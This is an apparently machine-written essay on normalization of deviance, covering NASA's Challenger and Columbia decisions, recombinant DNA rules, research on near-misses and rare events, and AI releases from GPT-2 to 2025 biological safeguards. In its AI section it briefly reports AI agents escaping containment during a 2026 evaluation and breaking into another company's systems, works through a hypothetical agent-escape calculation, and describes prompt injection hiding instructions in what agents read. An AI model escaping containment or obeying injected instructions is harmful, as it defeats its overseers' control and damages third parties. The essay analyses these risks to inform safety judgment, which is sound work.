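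One of NASA's safety checks made damage to the O-rings in the space shuttle's boosters more common. Before each flight, technicians tested the O-rings by blowing compressed air into the joints, which left holes in the protective putty that jets of gas could later pass through to reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage in those joints rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew about the holes but wanted the stronger test of the seal.

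The coldest launch before the *Challenger* disaster was on 24 January 1985, with the joints at 53°F (12°C). Gas blew past primary O-rings in both boosters, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, but called the condition "acceptable", though "not desirable". The warning about temperature appeared in an 18-page briefing for an intermediate review but not in the one-page version that reached NASA's top-level review.

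In April 1985, the primary O-ring in a space shuttle booster's nozzle joint failed to seal. Hot gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and eroded the backup ring too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint, which required NASA to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. He waived the constraint for the next six flights and again for *Challenger*'s last. Mulloy testified that reviewers had to ask whether the latest damage lay "within our experience base". Each flight that returned with damage added to that experience, so the worst damage NASA had accepted helped set the standard for the next review.

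### The eve of the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at Challenger's launch the next morning. In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the joints had flown. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers and about ten of its engineers then left the call to confer, and two of the engineers kept arguing against a launch. A senior manager asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the group rejoined the call, Thiokol recommended launching.

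Roger Boisjoly, one of those two engineers, told the Presidential Commission that it had been "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly. That evening, his team instead looked for proof that the motor would fail and could not find any.

The flight record contained better evidence than anyone presented. The managers compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, and saw no pattern because gas had also blown past a ring on one flight at 75°F. The commission later added the undamaged flights. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer had damage in the joints between segments, compared with all four flights at 63°F or colder. If damage had been unrelated to temperature, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

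*Challenger*'s joints were at 31°F when it launched, 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. Because the earlier launches had all been warmer, their success was weak evidence that this one would be safe. Similarly, a harmless record at one level of AI capability can be weak evidence of safety at a much higher level.

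### What 24 safe flights could show

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. About 1 in 25 other solid-fuel rockets had failed, which gave no support to the managers' estimate. Feynman thought that even with special care, engineers could not get the rate down to 1 in 1,000.

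The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* were weak evidence for deciding between the engineers' and managers' estimates of the risk. A run of 24 flights without a loss had a 79 percent chance of happening if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were, so the record favoured the managers' estimate by only about 1.3 to 1. NASA flew the shuttle 135 times in all and lost two, or about 1 in 68. At the managers' estimate, the chance of two or more losses in that many flights was less than one in a million.

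Feynman argued that the damaged rings were far more informative than the safe landings. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion was only a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail in a test. He compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge still stands but has no safety factor, because its designers intended no crack at all. Until engineers understood what caused the erosion, they had no reason to expect it to stop at that depth.

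Feynman found a similar loosening in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. At first, NASA would certify an engine for a given running time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. After turbine blades cracked at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, which left no margin. NASA also came to count a blade as failed only if it had broken completely, although aviation regulators counted a crack as a failure. By NASA's definition, no engine had ever failed. An organisation that redefines failure can keep a clean record without making its equipment any safer.

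### Why NASA kept flying

Vaughan had expected to find misconduct, but the original records in the National Archives showed that NASA had a clear decision procedure and consistently followed it, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The people who approved the flights thought it was safe to fly.

Their belief makes more sense when the evidence is considered in the order it arrived. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Other damage seemed to come from freak conditions, such as the cold of January 1985, which Thiokol called the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Once damage appeared on most flights, engineers took it as a sign that the machine was running as predicted, and each safe return reassured them further.

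Production pressure made that reassurance harder to question, because NASA needed to keep to its launch schedule to secure money from Congress each year. NASA still stopped flights for problems that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. The pressure had the most effect on ambiguous problems, where a thorough investigation would have delayed launches and the shuttle seemed to be flying safely anyway.

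Information also failed to reach people who might have intervened. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, meaning that the division of labour and layers of reporting hide how serious a problem is, even when nobody conceals anything. Senior officials knew that rings eroded but depended on the booster engineers to tell them what the erosion meant. The officials who approved *Challenger*'s launch did not know about the constraint or its waivers. NASA's chief engineer told the commission that he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 if he had known then that the joint had no dependable backup.

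Safety officials were too weak to correct this. NASA's internal safety organisation depended on NASA for its money and authority, lost staff and could not run its own tests. An outside panel was more independent but inspected too rarely to find problems that the engineers had not already called serious.

NASA repeated the sequence with foam insulation, which broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and struck the orbiter on every mission. Managers came to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a large piece hit *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and managers turned down engineers' request for satellite images of the damage. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. NASA had replaced managers and rewritten procedures after *Challenger*, but local safety offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. In *NASA Revisited*,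 Vaughan (2006) recalls that her book ended by predicting another accident.

### Objections to Vaughan's account

Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, thinks Vaughan's book lets the managers off too lightly by describing the disaster as a mistake that grew out of the banality of organisational life. NASA's leaders chose to cut safety staff and testing, and chose a booster design that its own evaluators had ranked last of four on engineering. The evening before the launch, managers overrode the engineers who knew the joint best, and nobody told the crew. Allinson sees these as irresponsible choices by people who did not put safety first.

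The disagreement affects whether *Challenger* is a case of upward drift. On Vaughan's account, NASA's belief about the danger changed after successful flights, while on Allinson's, its leaders had mainly decided to accept more risk, much of it on behalf of people who didn't know about it. Both probably happened. The second accident, 17 years later and with largely different people involved, supports Vaughan's view that replacing the managers would not have been enough. It is also compatible with Allinson's view, since budgets and schedules were choices too.

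Hindsight is a problem for any such history. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle with anomalies in many parts on every mission, and investigators who know which anomaly killed the crew can easily pick out the warnings about it. Vaughan cautions that a disaster draws attention to everything that went wrong and away from the mistakes that earlier reforms prevented. But some of the warnings were plain at the time. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that a failure like April's in a joint between segments could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order".

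Scholars study normalization of deviance mostly in organisations that suffered disasters, which can make relaxing safety rules look more dangerous than it is. Suppose 200 organisations relax a safety rule after a good record, and four of them later have a catastrophe. Investigators find a history of relaxed rules in all four and conclude that relaxing rules leads to catastrophe. Nobody investigates the other 196. To learn how dangerous relaxation is, researchers would need to know how many organisations relaxed their rules without harm, and how often those that kept their rules had disasters. *Challenger* and *Columbia* show how a mistaken relaxation can happen, but not that most relaxations are mistaken.

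### When scientists were right to relax

The early rules for genetic engineering are a useful comparison. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a laboratory bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under strict containment. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 that banned some experiments and required special laboratories or weakened bacteria for many others. The agency relaxed the rules substantially from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments with K-12, the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, needed only basic precautions.

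Years of harmless research contributed to the change, but scientists also tested the feared chain of events directly. When volunteers swallowed K-12, it disappeared from their guts within days. Infectious disease specialists who met in 1977 concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn the strain into an epidemic germ. In an experiment designed as a worst case, researchers at the National Institutes of Health put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into K-12. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. Infections would have made the case for strict rules much stronger.

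NASA's safe flights showed that the shuttle could survive the conditions it had met, but revealed little about how close it had come to failing. Thiokol did run one experiment on that question in 1985. Its engineers compressed an O-ring between metal plates, moved the plates apart as a booster joint would, and timed how long the rubber took to regain contact. At 100°F it never lost contact, and at 75°F it took 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. Thiokol sent Marshall the results in August, but its presentation on the seals the next month did not mention temperature.

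The biologists worked out how the harm would occur, tried to produce it, and loosened their rules when they could not. Even then, they kept special review for some experiments, such as cloning genes for potent toxins. The engineers also tried to find out how the harm would occur and got an alarming answer, but the flights continued.

The historian Susan Wright has argued that political and commercial pressure drove much of this relaxation, and that experts narrowed the question to whether K-12 could start an epidemic, which drew attention away from risks to laboratory workers. Decades without a recombinant epidemic make the decision look better now than anyone could have shown it to be in 1979. Still, the experiments gave regulators a reason to relax the rules before that record existed.

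### AI companies

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the conditions that led to the *Challenger* disaster are present at the companies building the most advanced AI. These companies compete with one another while the United States competes with China, so safety work that might delay a release becomes a burden. When a model passes its tests and does no visible harm, the model seems safe and the tests seem adequate. Safety researchers may lack the power to influence a release, and several have resigned, saying that their companies put products ahead of safety. Outside bodies struggle to match the companies' expertise.

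AI companies do much of the oversight themselves, writing, applying and enforcing their own safety frameworks. Barkett and colleagues compare this to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing employees had carried out much of the safety analysis on behalf of the regulator. An AI company could likewise follow all its rules and still drift towards laxer standards, because the people applying the rules also decide what counts as acceptable.

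The evidence for some of these claims is thin. Barkett and colleagues write that people who urge caution at AI companies now bear the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did before the *Challenger* launch. Participants in the launch decision described that reversal of the burden under oath, but the four works cited for AI are all general discussions of AI competition or safety, and three date from before 2019. More direct evidence may be emerging. In June 2026, OpenAI staff judged a warning harmless, and a month later AI agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into another company's systems.

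Vaughan's idea also applies, more narrowly, to the trust people place in AI agents, programs that can act on a user's behalf. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the security writer Johann Rehberger, who observes that companies increasingly let unreliable model output trigger consequential actions. These agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and companies gradually drop human checks because "it worked last time". Rehberger argues that people easily mistake an absence of successful attacks for security. A thousand safe runs are weak evidence that an agent is secure if nobody was attacking it, and attackers may not try until the agent controls something worth stealing.

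Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their comparison. Engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, whereas people often can't tell whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. AI companies also employ large safety teams and discuss these risks more openly than NASA or Boeing did, although awareness may not help if the incentives stay the same. Barkett and colleagues treat companies and states as if they drifted in the same way, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Most importantly, they accept that the resignations and the revisions of companies' safety frameworks are consistent with both normalization and organisations learning under difficult conditions.

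One proposed test would distinguish companies that are learning from those that are normalizing deviance. Researchers would collect successive versions of the companies' frameworks, record how each revision changed the rules, and compare its date with the dates of other events. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the rules should become more permissive over time.

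Barkett and colleagues expect learning to qualify or strengthen the capability thresholds in these frameworks. The recombinant DNA rules are a counterexample, since scientists loosened them after learning that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Dates alone may not show whether evidence or commercial pressure led to a change. In 1978, companies were racing to make insulin with engineered bacteria just as evidence about containment was coming in, so a researcher comparing dates could have found support for either explanation. A rival's release of an AI model creates the same ambiguity, because it adds to commercial pressure and, if the model does no harm, also provides some evidence about safety.

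Researchers would therefore need to examine the reasons for a revision as well as its timing. Suppose a company decides to release a model with a biological capability that its framework had treated as dangerous. If it ran a trial capable of detecting whether the model made novices much better at dangerous laboratory work, and found no such effect, the decision would resemble the relaxation of the DNA rules, even if a competitor had released a similar model the week before. If the company's only argument is that earlier models caused no trouble, it is reasoning as NASA did about the O-rings.

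## How people judge near-misses, rare disasters and false alarms

NASA's managers worked under pressure to launch and relied on reports that left out warnings. People in experiments face neither problem, yet many are still more reassured by a lucky escape or a short record without harm than they should be. The same habits could raise estimates of the AI danger threshold.

### Near-misses that pass for successes

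A *near-miss* is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near-miss as after a success, and only a failure made a significant difference to the ratings.

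In further experiments, people who knew of a near-miss chose a riskier course than people who did not, because the situation felt less dangerous to them. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these people felt safer without necessarily lowering the probability they gave to failure, so their choice may not have come from reasonably inferring that failure was less likely because a project had survived. They suggest that the feeling comes from mental associations, while a calculated probability comes from applying rules.

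An official could therefore keep giving the same probability of an AI catastrophe while worrying about it less and approving more systems. The official would in effect be accepting more risk without having decided to, and anyone who tracked only the stated estimate would see no change.

### What a harmless escape should teach

Suppose an AI developer thinks its containment is equally likely to be sound or weak. An AI agent escapes in 1 test run in 100 if the containment is sound, and in 20 in 100 if it is weak. Either way, half of all escapes do serious harm. A run with no escape should lower the developer's probability that the containment is weak from 50 to about 45 percent. A run in which the agent escapes but does no harm should raise it to about 95 percent. A developer who records either run as "no harm" will put the probability at about 47 percent, and so will become slightly more confident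 in the containment even after an escape.

A harmless escape can still be reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that a smaller share of escapes do harm. If the developer began by thinking every value of that share equally likely, one harmless escape would lower the expected share from a half to a third. But the escape also raises the estimated chance of another escape. On these numbers, the chance of serious harm in the next run rises overall from 5.25 to about 6.4 percent, whereas a run with no escape would have lowered it to about 4.7 percent.

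People have more reason to feel reassured by a near-miss when they already know how often the hazard occurs. Coastal residents have long records of hurricanes, so an owner whose house survives one learns mainly how sturdy the house is. Developers have no such records of AI agents escaping, so an escape is also evidence of how often escapes happen. A harmless escape is some evidence that a second safeguard works if that safeguard stopped the agent as its designers intended, but not if the agent merely found nothing worth attacking.

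### How the telling changes the response

People can see the same near-miss as a disaster that did not happen or as one that almost did. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who see it as a disaster that did not happen underestimate later danger and make riskier decisions. *Close encounters*, Dillon's account of this research, calls near-misses "resilient" if they seem to show a system's strength and "vulnerable" if they expose its weakness. Stressing how nearly an event caused harm counteracts the usual effect and makes people more likely to protect themselves than they would be after a resilient near-miss.

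In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley tested how learning about past near-misses affects people's response to a hurricane threat. Participants who learned of a near-miss with no bad consequences were less likely to take protective measures than those who learned nothing about the past or who learned of a near-miss with striking negative details. The harmless near-miss made people more optimistic, which helped explain why they took fewer precautions, but it did not change their general willingness to take risks. In earlier experiments on flood insurance, people who had been through a near-miss perceived less risk even though the researchers gave them information suggesting that the risk was high, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

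A company whose AI agent left its test environment might truthfully report either that the agent damaged nothing or that it reached passwords it happened not to use. These results suggest that readers of the first report would probably want fewer new safeguards than readers of the second. The experiments don't show which report is fairer, and emphasizing what might have happened can exaggerate the danger if a safeguard worked as intended.

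Leaders can affect whether their staff notice near-misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. NASA recognised more of them as near-misses when its leaders emphasised a project's importance, and when they emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency. Earlier trouble might explain this pattern, by making engineers more watchful and prompting leaders to talk more about safety. But in experiments, MBA students and NASA managers examined near-misses more critically after subtle prompts about accountability or a project's significance, which suggests that emphasis from leaders does make some difference.

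Decisions about frontier AI usually involve several people, and Dillon considers it an open question which interpretation of a near-miss prevails when some members of a group see resilience and others see vulnerability. People may also start with opposing views of the technology, as participants did in the psychologist Scott Plous's experiments on technological breakdowns.

### Learning a risk by reading about it or living with it

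Doctors and parents can disagree about a vaccine even when they know the same statistics. A parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a common childhood vaccine, while a doctor has vaccinated many children and probably never seen this happen. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) uses this example to introduce an experiment on whether the way people learn about a rare outcome changes how much it affects their choices.

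They gave 100 students at the Technion, a university in Israel, choices between gambles in which each point was worth two cents. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each click drew an outcome at random from that button's gamble, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems. Four of the problems offered a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble:

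| Certain outcome | Gamble | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Lose 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |
| Win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |

Students who had sampled chose as if the rare outcome, good or bad, mattered less than its odds warranted, while those who had read the odds tended to choose as if it mattered more. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. The problem most like a decision about whether to build a more capable AI system offered a sure loss of 3 or a gamble that risked losing 32, since holding back brings a sure loss and going ahead usually does no harm but may occasionally do a great deal. Twice as many students took that gamble after sampling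 as after reading the odds.

### How much comes from small samples

Much of this effect requires no error in reasoning. Students drew a median of 15 outcomes per problem, about seven from each button. In seven draws, someone has a 48 percent chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10 percent of the time. Larger samples are misleading less often, but they still underrepresent a rare outcome more often than they overrepresent it. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from such a gamble, they will see the rare outcome twice on average, but about 392 of them will see it once or never, 285 exactly twice and 323 more often.

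The students based their choices on the outcomes they had happened to draw. In the problem with the possible loss of 32, twelve of the 25 who sampled drew that loss less often than its odds implied, and all twelve took the gamble. Only six of the other 13 did. Recent draws also seemed to influence students more than earlier ones. The average payoffs in the later half of a student's draws correctly predicted 75 percent of final choices, compared with 59 percent for the earlier half. A rare loss is unlikely to have happened recently, so it has less influence even on someone who has seen it.

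Some researchers have argued that small samples explain the whole effect. On this account, people judge their samples sensibly, but the samples contain too few rare events. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) traces the argument to a 2006 paper by Craig Fox and Liat Hadar.

The largest body of evidence suggests that small samples are the main reason people choose differently when they learn from experience than when they are told the odds, but not the only reason. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap between the two kinds of choice averaged about 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on the measure. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible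 outcome in 36 percent of trials.

Wulff and colleagues then picked out trials in which people's samples closely matched the true odds. A gap remained in five of the six problems that had enough such trials to analyse. Experiments designed to reduce or remove sampling error also left a gap, averaging about 15 points and ranging from 3.5 to 26. These figures are not a reliable measure of how much of the gap small samples leave unexplained, because some of the methods also changed other things, for instance by making people draw 100 times. Recency is an uncertain explanation for the rest, since only 10 of the 21 studies that looked for it found it.

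Some of the remaining gap may not be a mistake. A person who samples knows only what the sample contained, not the true chance, and so has less reason than a person who reads the odds to be confident that either option is better. In *Sample decisions with description and experience*, Klingebiel and Zhu (2023) separate what people know from how they learned it, and propose the difference in what they know as a new explanation for the gap.

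When people chose between a gamble and a certain outcome, Wulff and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points. When both options were gambles, the gap almost disappeared on one measure and shrank substantially on the other. A government that sees a pause in AI development as safe but costly faces something like the first kind of choice. One that thinks a pause might hand victory to a rival sees risks on both sides, so the laboratory results give less reason to expect experience with harmless systems to sway it.

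Even people who have read the odds beforehand can come to discount a rare loss. In one task, people repeatedly chose between losing 1 for certain and taking a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to prefer the certain loss, but within five rounds of seeing the results they switched to the gamble. The chance of no large loss in five rounds is about 77 percent, so most people's early experience would have been reassuring. Similarly, many AI researchers read the warnings before they spent years watching capable systems do no catastrophic harm.

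Publishing more facts about rare disasters may not correct this. According to *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive* (2016), after the Loma Prieta earthquake in California, people insuring their homes lowered their estimates of the risk as information spread about where and how often earthquakes occur. Their new estimates may have been more accurate. A register of AI incidents that contained many small failures and no catastrophe could also leave its readers less worried.

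### Warnings followed by no disaster

According to AIHA's workplace safety article *Interpreting near misses*, safety professionals often see a near-miss as a warning, but most people see it as a false alarm until something bad happens. False alarms could also raise threshold estimates if they lead people to ignore warnings. Tornadoes are a good test of whether people respond this way, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms and the share varies from place to place.

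*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes since 1986 in areas with different false-alarm rates and found strong statistical evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons explained that a tornado is more likely to kill people if it strikes an area with an above-average false-alarm rate. Forecasters had by then adopted what he called "a higher threshold for warning", so they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to shelter, but Simmons saw merit in having fewer false alarms.

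Surveys, however, suggest that false alarms do little to stop people from acting on later warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States in four surveys. Residents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their beliefs about the local false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. Neither the actual rate nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to shelter. In 1996 some people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon recounts that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter also found that these needless evacuations played only a minor role in people's decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

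The tornado findings are difficult to reconcile. Casualties depend on how people actually responded, which surveys capture only through self-report, but they also depend on housing, the time of day and other local conditions, some of which may be correlated with frequent false alarms. The survey result makes it doubtful that people consciously discount warnings because they know the local false-alarm rate, though they could become less responsive without being able to state that rate.

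Even if false alarms make people ignore later warnings, ignoring them may be unwise. If being caught unprotected is 1,000 times as bad as sheltering, sheltering is worthwhile whenever the chance of a strike is above 1 in 1,000. Laplace's rule still gives someone whose ten warnings about AI all proved wrong a 1-in-12 chance of being right about the next. Whether to act on that chance depends on how severe the harm would be and how disruptive acting would be, and pausing AI development is far more disruptive than sheltering for an hour.

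A tornado warning is for a specific place and time, so people soon know whether it was right. Researchers who warn about AI often claim only that a capability could lead to harm. When no harm follows, critics can say that the researchers raised a false alarm, while the researchers can reply that the danger is still ahead or that the warning led people to prevent it.

### From the laboratory to AI experts

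In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, rare outcomes had a 2.5 to 20 percent chance of occurring, and the largest payoff was 64 cents. Students drew repeatedly from gambles that never changed, and could see the worst outcome several times before they chose. AI experts watch a series of changing systems and have never observed an AI catastrophe, which makes the problem of small samples worse. Unlike the students, they can partly compensate by testing how a disaster might happen, as the biologists did with recombinant DNA.

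NASA's staff showed the near-miss effect despite their expertise, though their work gave them good reason to take close calls seriously. But they were rating a manager in an experiment, and might have judged more carefully if they had been investigating a machine they knew. Long experience may itself make a rare harm seem remote, as it seems to have done for the doctors in the vaccine example. If AI developers resemble those doctors, using capable systems every day would make them worry less than people who have only read the warnings. But developers also see failures that outsiders never hear about, which could make them worry more.

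The experiments do not show that raising a threshold estimate is a mistake. People who learn about a rare disaster only from descriptions tend to act as if it were more likely than described. Early fears about AI may therefore have been too strong, and some of the later reassurance may have corrected them. In the laboratory, researchers can tell a correction from an overcorrection because they set the odds themselves. They cannot do this for AI, where the descriptions are arguments and estimates by people who do not know the odds.

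## AI capabilities once feared, then released: the record since 2019

When a company releases an AI system that people had feared and no disaster follows, the fear may have been mistaken, safeguards may have prevented the harm, the harm may be slow or hard to see, or the warning may have been about something that hasn't happened yet. Only a mistaken fear is a reason to believe that the danger threshold is higher than people had thought. Good safeguards also raise the true threshold, but only while they stay in place and keep working.

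### GPT-2

OpenAI held back GPT-2 in February 2019 because it worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It was not acting out of fear of a catastrophe. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and wanted to give the field time to discuss the consequences before they did.

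Some outsiders thought OpenAI was overstating the danger. EFF, an American digital-rights group, objected that the company had hinted at risks without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned the fanfare. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the field would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was setting one.

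OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November. By then its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had seen little sign of misuse beyond some discussion of spam and phishing. It admitted that it could not know of every threat, and a phishing email written by GPT-2 would be hard to tell from any other.

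The fear was probably too strong for GPT-2 itself, but it has been more accurate as a forecast about later models. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent, and it added in August 2019 that the problems of large models would grow over time. By 2025 the company was investigating influence operations that used its products, according to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

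OpenAI never suggested that anyone might lose control of GPT-2, which people often cite as AI's first false alarm. Its release provides some evidence about how quickly people misuse a new tool, but almost none about how capable a system must be before people could lose control of it.

### The call to pause beyond GPT-4

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures. Staff at the institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter raised the prospect of a flood of propaganda, mass automation of jobs and the loss of control of civilisation. It asked companies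 to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4, so GPT-4 itself could stay on the market. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) suggested measuring a model's power by the total computation used to train it. It also cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as proof that scientists could stop and take stock.

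No company paused. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the work was still advancing rapidly six months later, although the letter had made it more normal to voice deep fears about AI. Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that after a year the companies had, if anything, sped up. Systems far more capable than GPT-4 have since come into wide use, and civilisation is still under human control. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group sceptical of such warnings, noted in June that "humans are still around" after three years of progress.

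How much this counts against the letter depends on how likely its supporters thought a catastrophe was. The letter gave neither a date nor a probability. Aguirre argued that developers did not know what the next generation would be able to do, and should not find out by building it. Suppose a signatory thought each new generation carried a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, while a critic thought there was no chance. If the signatory was right, the chance of three harmless generations in a row would be about 86 percent. Someone who had considered the two views equally likely should now favour the critic by 54 to 46. A signatory who had been nearly certain of disaster at the next level would have been plainly wrong.

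Safeguards are a weak explanation for the absence of catastrophe in this case. In the following year, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed a declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act. But Aguirre still considered the most powerful systems largely ungoverned. Some of the other harms described in the letter, such as propaganda and lost jobs, could build up over years without any single event to mark them.

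In September 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed it. The level at which the institute wanted companies to stop had therefore risen from anything more powerful than GPT-4 to AI far beyond human ability.

The institute's move to a higher target may not show upward drift in its threshold estimate, because a group's public demands are a poor guide to that estimate. Its demand became stricter as the target rose, from a six-month pause to a ban with no end date. Once companies had gone past GPT-4, a campaign to stop there no longer made sense, whatever its organisers believed about the systems in between. Campaigners also need a target that many people will oppose, and superintelligence may be a better one.

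### Biological safeguards before proof of danger

In 2025 the two leading American developers began treating their newest models as if they might help someone make a biological weapon, although neither had shown that the models could.

Anthropic acted first, under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets stricter levels of protection for more capable models. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which no earlier model had needed. Separate AI systems checked conversations in real time and blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. One limited how fast data could leave the company's computers, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file.

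Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed the stricter protections. Its policy required them unless it could show that a model was sufficiently far below the danger level. It had shown this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started preparing the protections anyway because it expected later models to come closer to that level.

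OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology when it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI treated the system as High without definitive evidence that it was, as Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, also told Fortune (2025). The test results were mixed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. The system answered four out of ten very hard biology questions correctly, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3, but did no better than o3 on some other tests. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating.

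In 2025 both companies left the danger threshold where it was, contrary to what upward drift would predict, and added protections before they were sure their models had reached it. As late as April, OpenAI had relied on its models' limitations to keep them safe in biology, and it could have raised its threshold as they approached it. The companies acted because they could not prove that their models were safe, whereas engineers who wanted to delay the *Challenger* launch had to prove that the shuttle would fail.

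The precaution applied to the safeguards, however, and both companies still released their models. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an essay on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, accused Anthropic of changing an earlier promise before the launch. One reader wondered whether the company had technically kept its word, since it had only treated the model as ASL-3 and never declared that it was.

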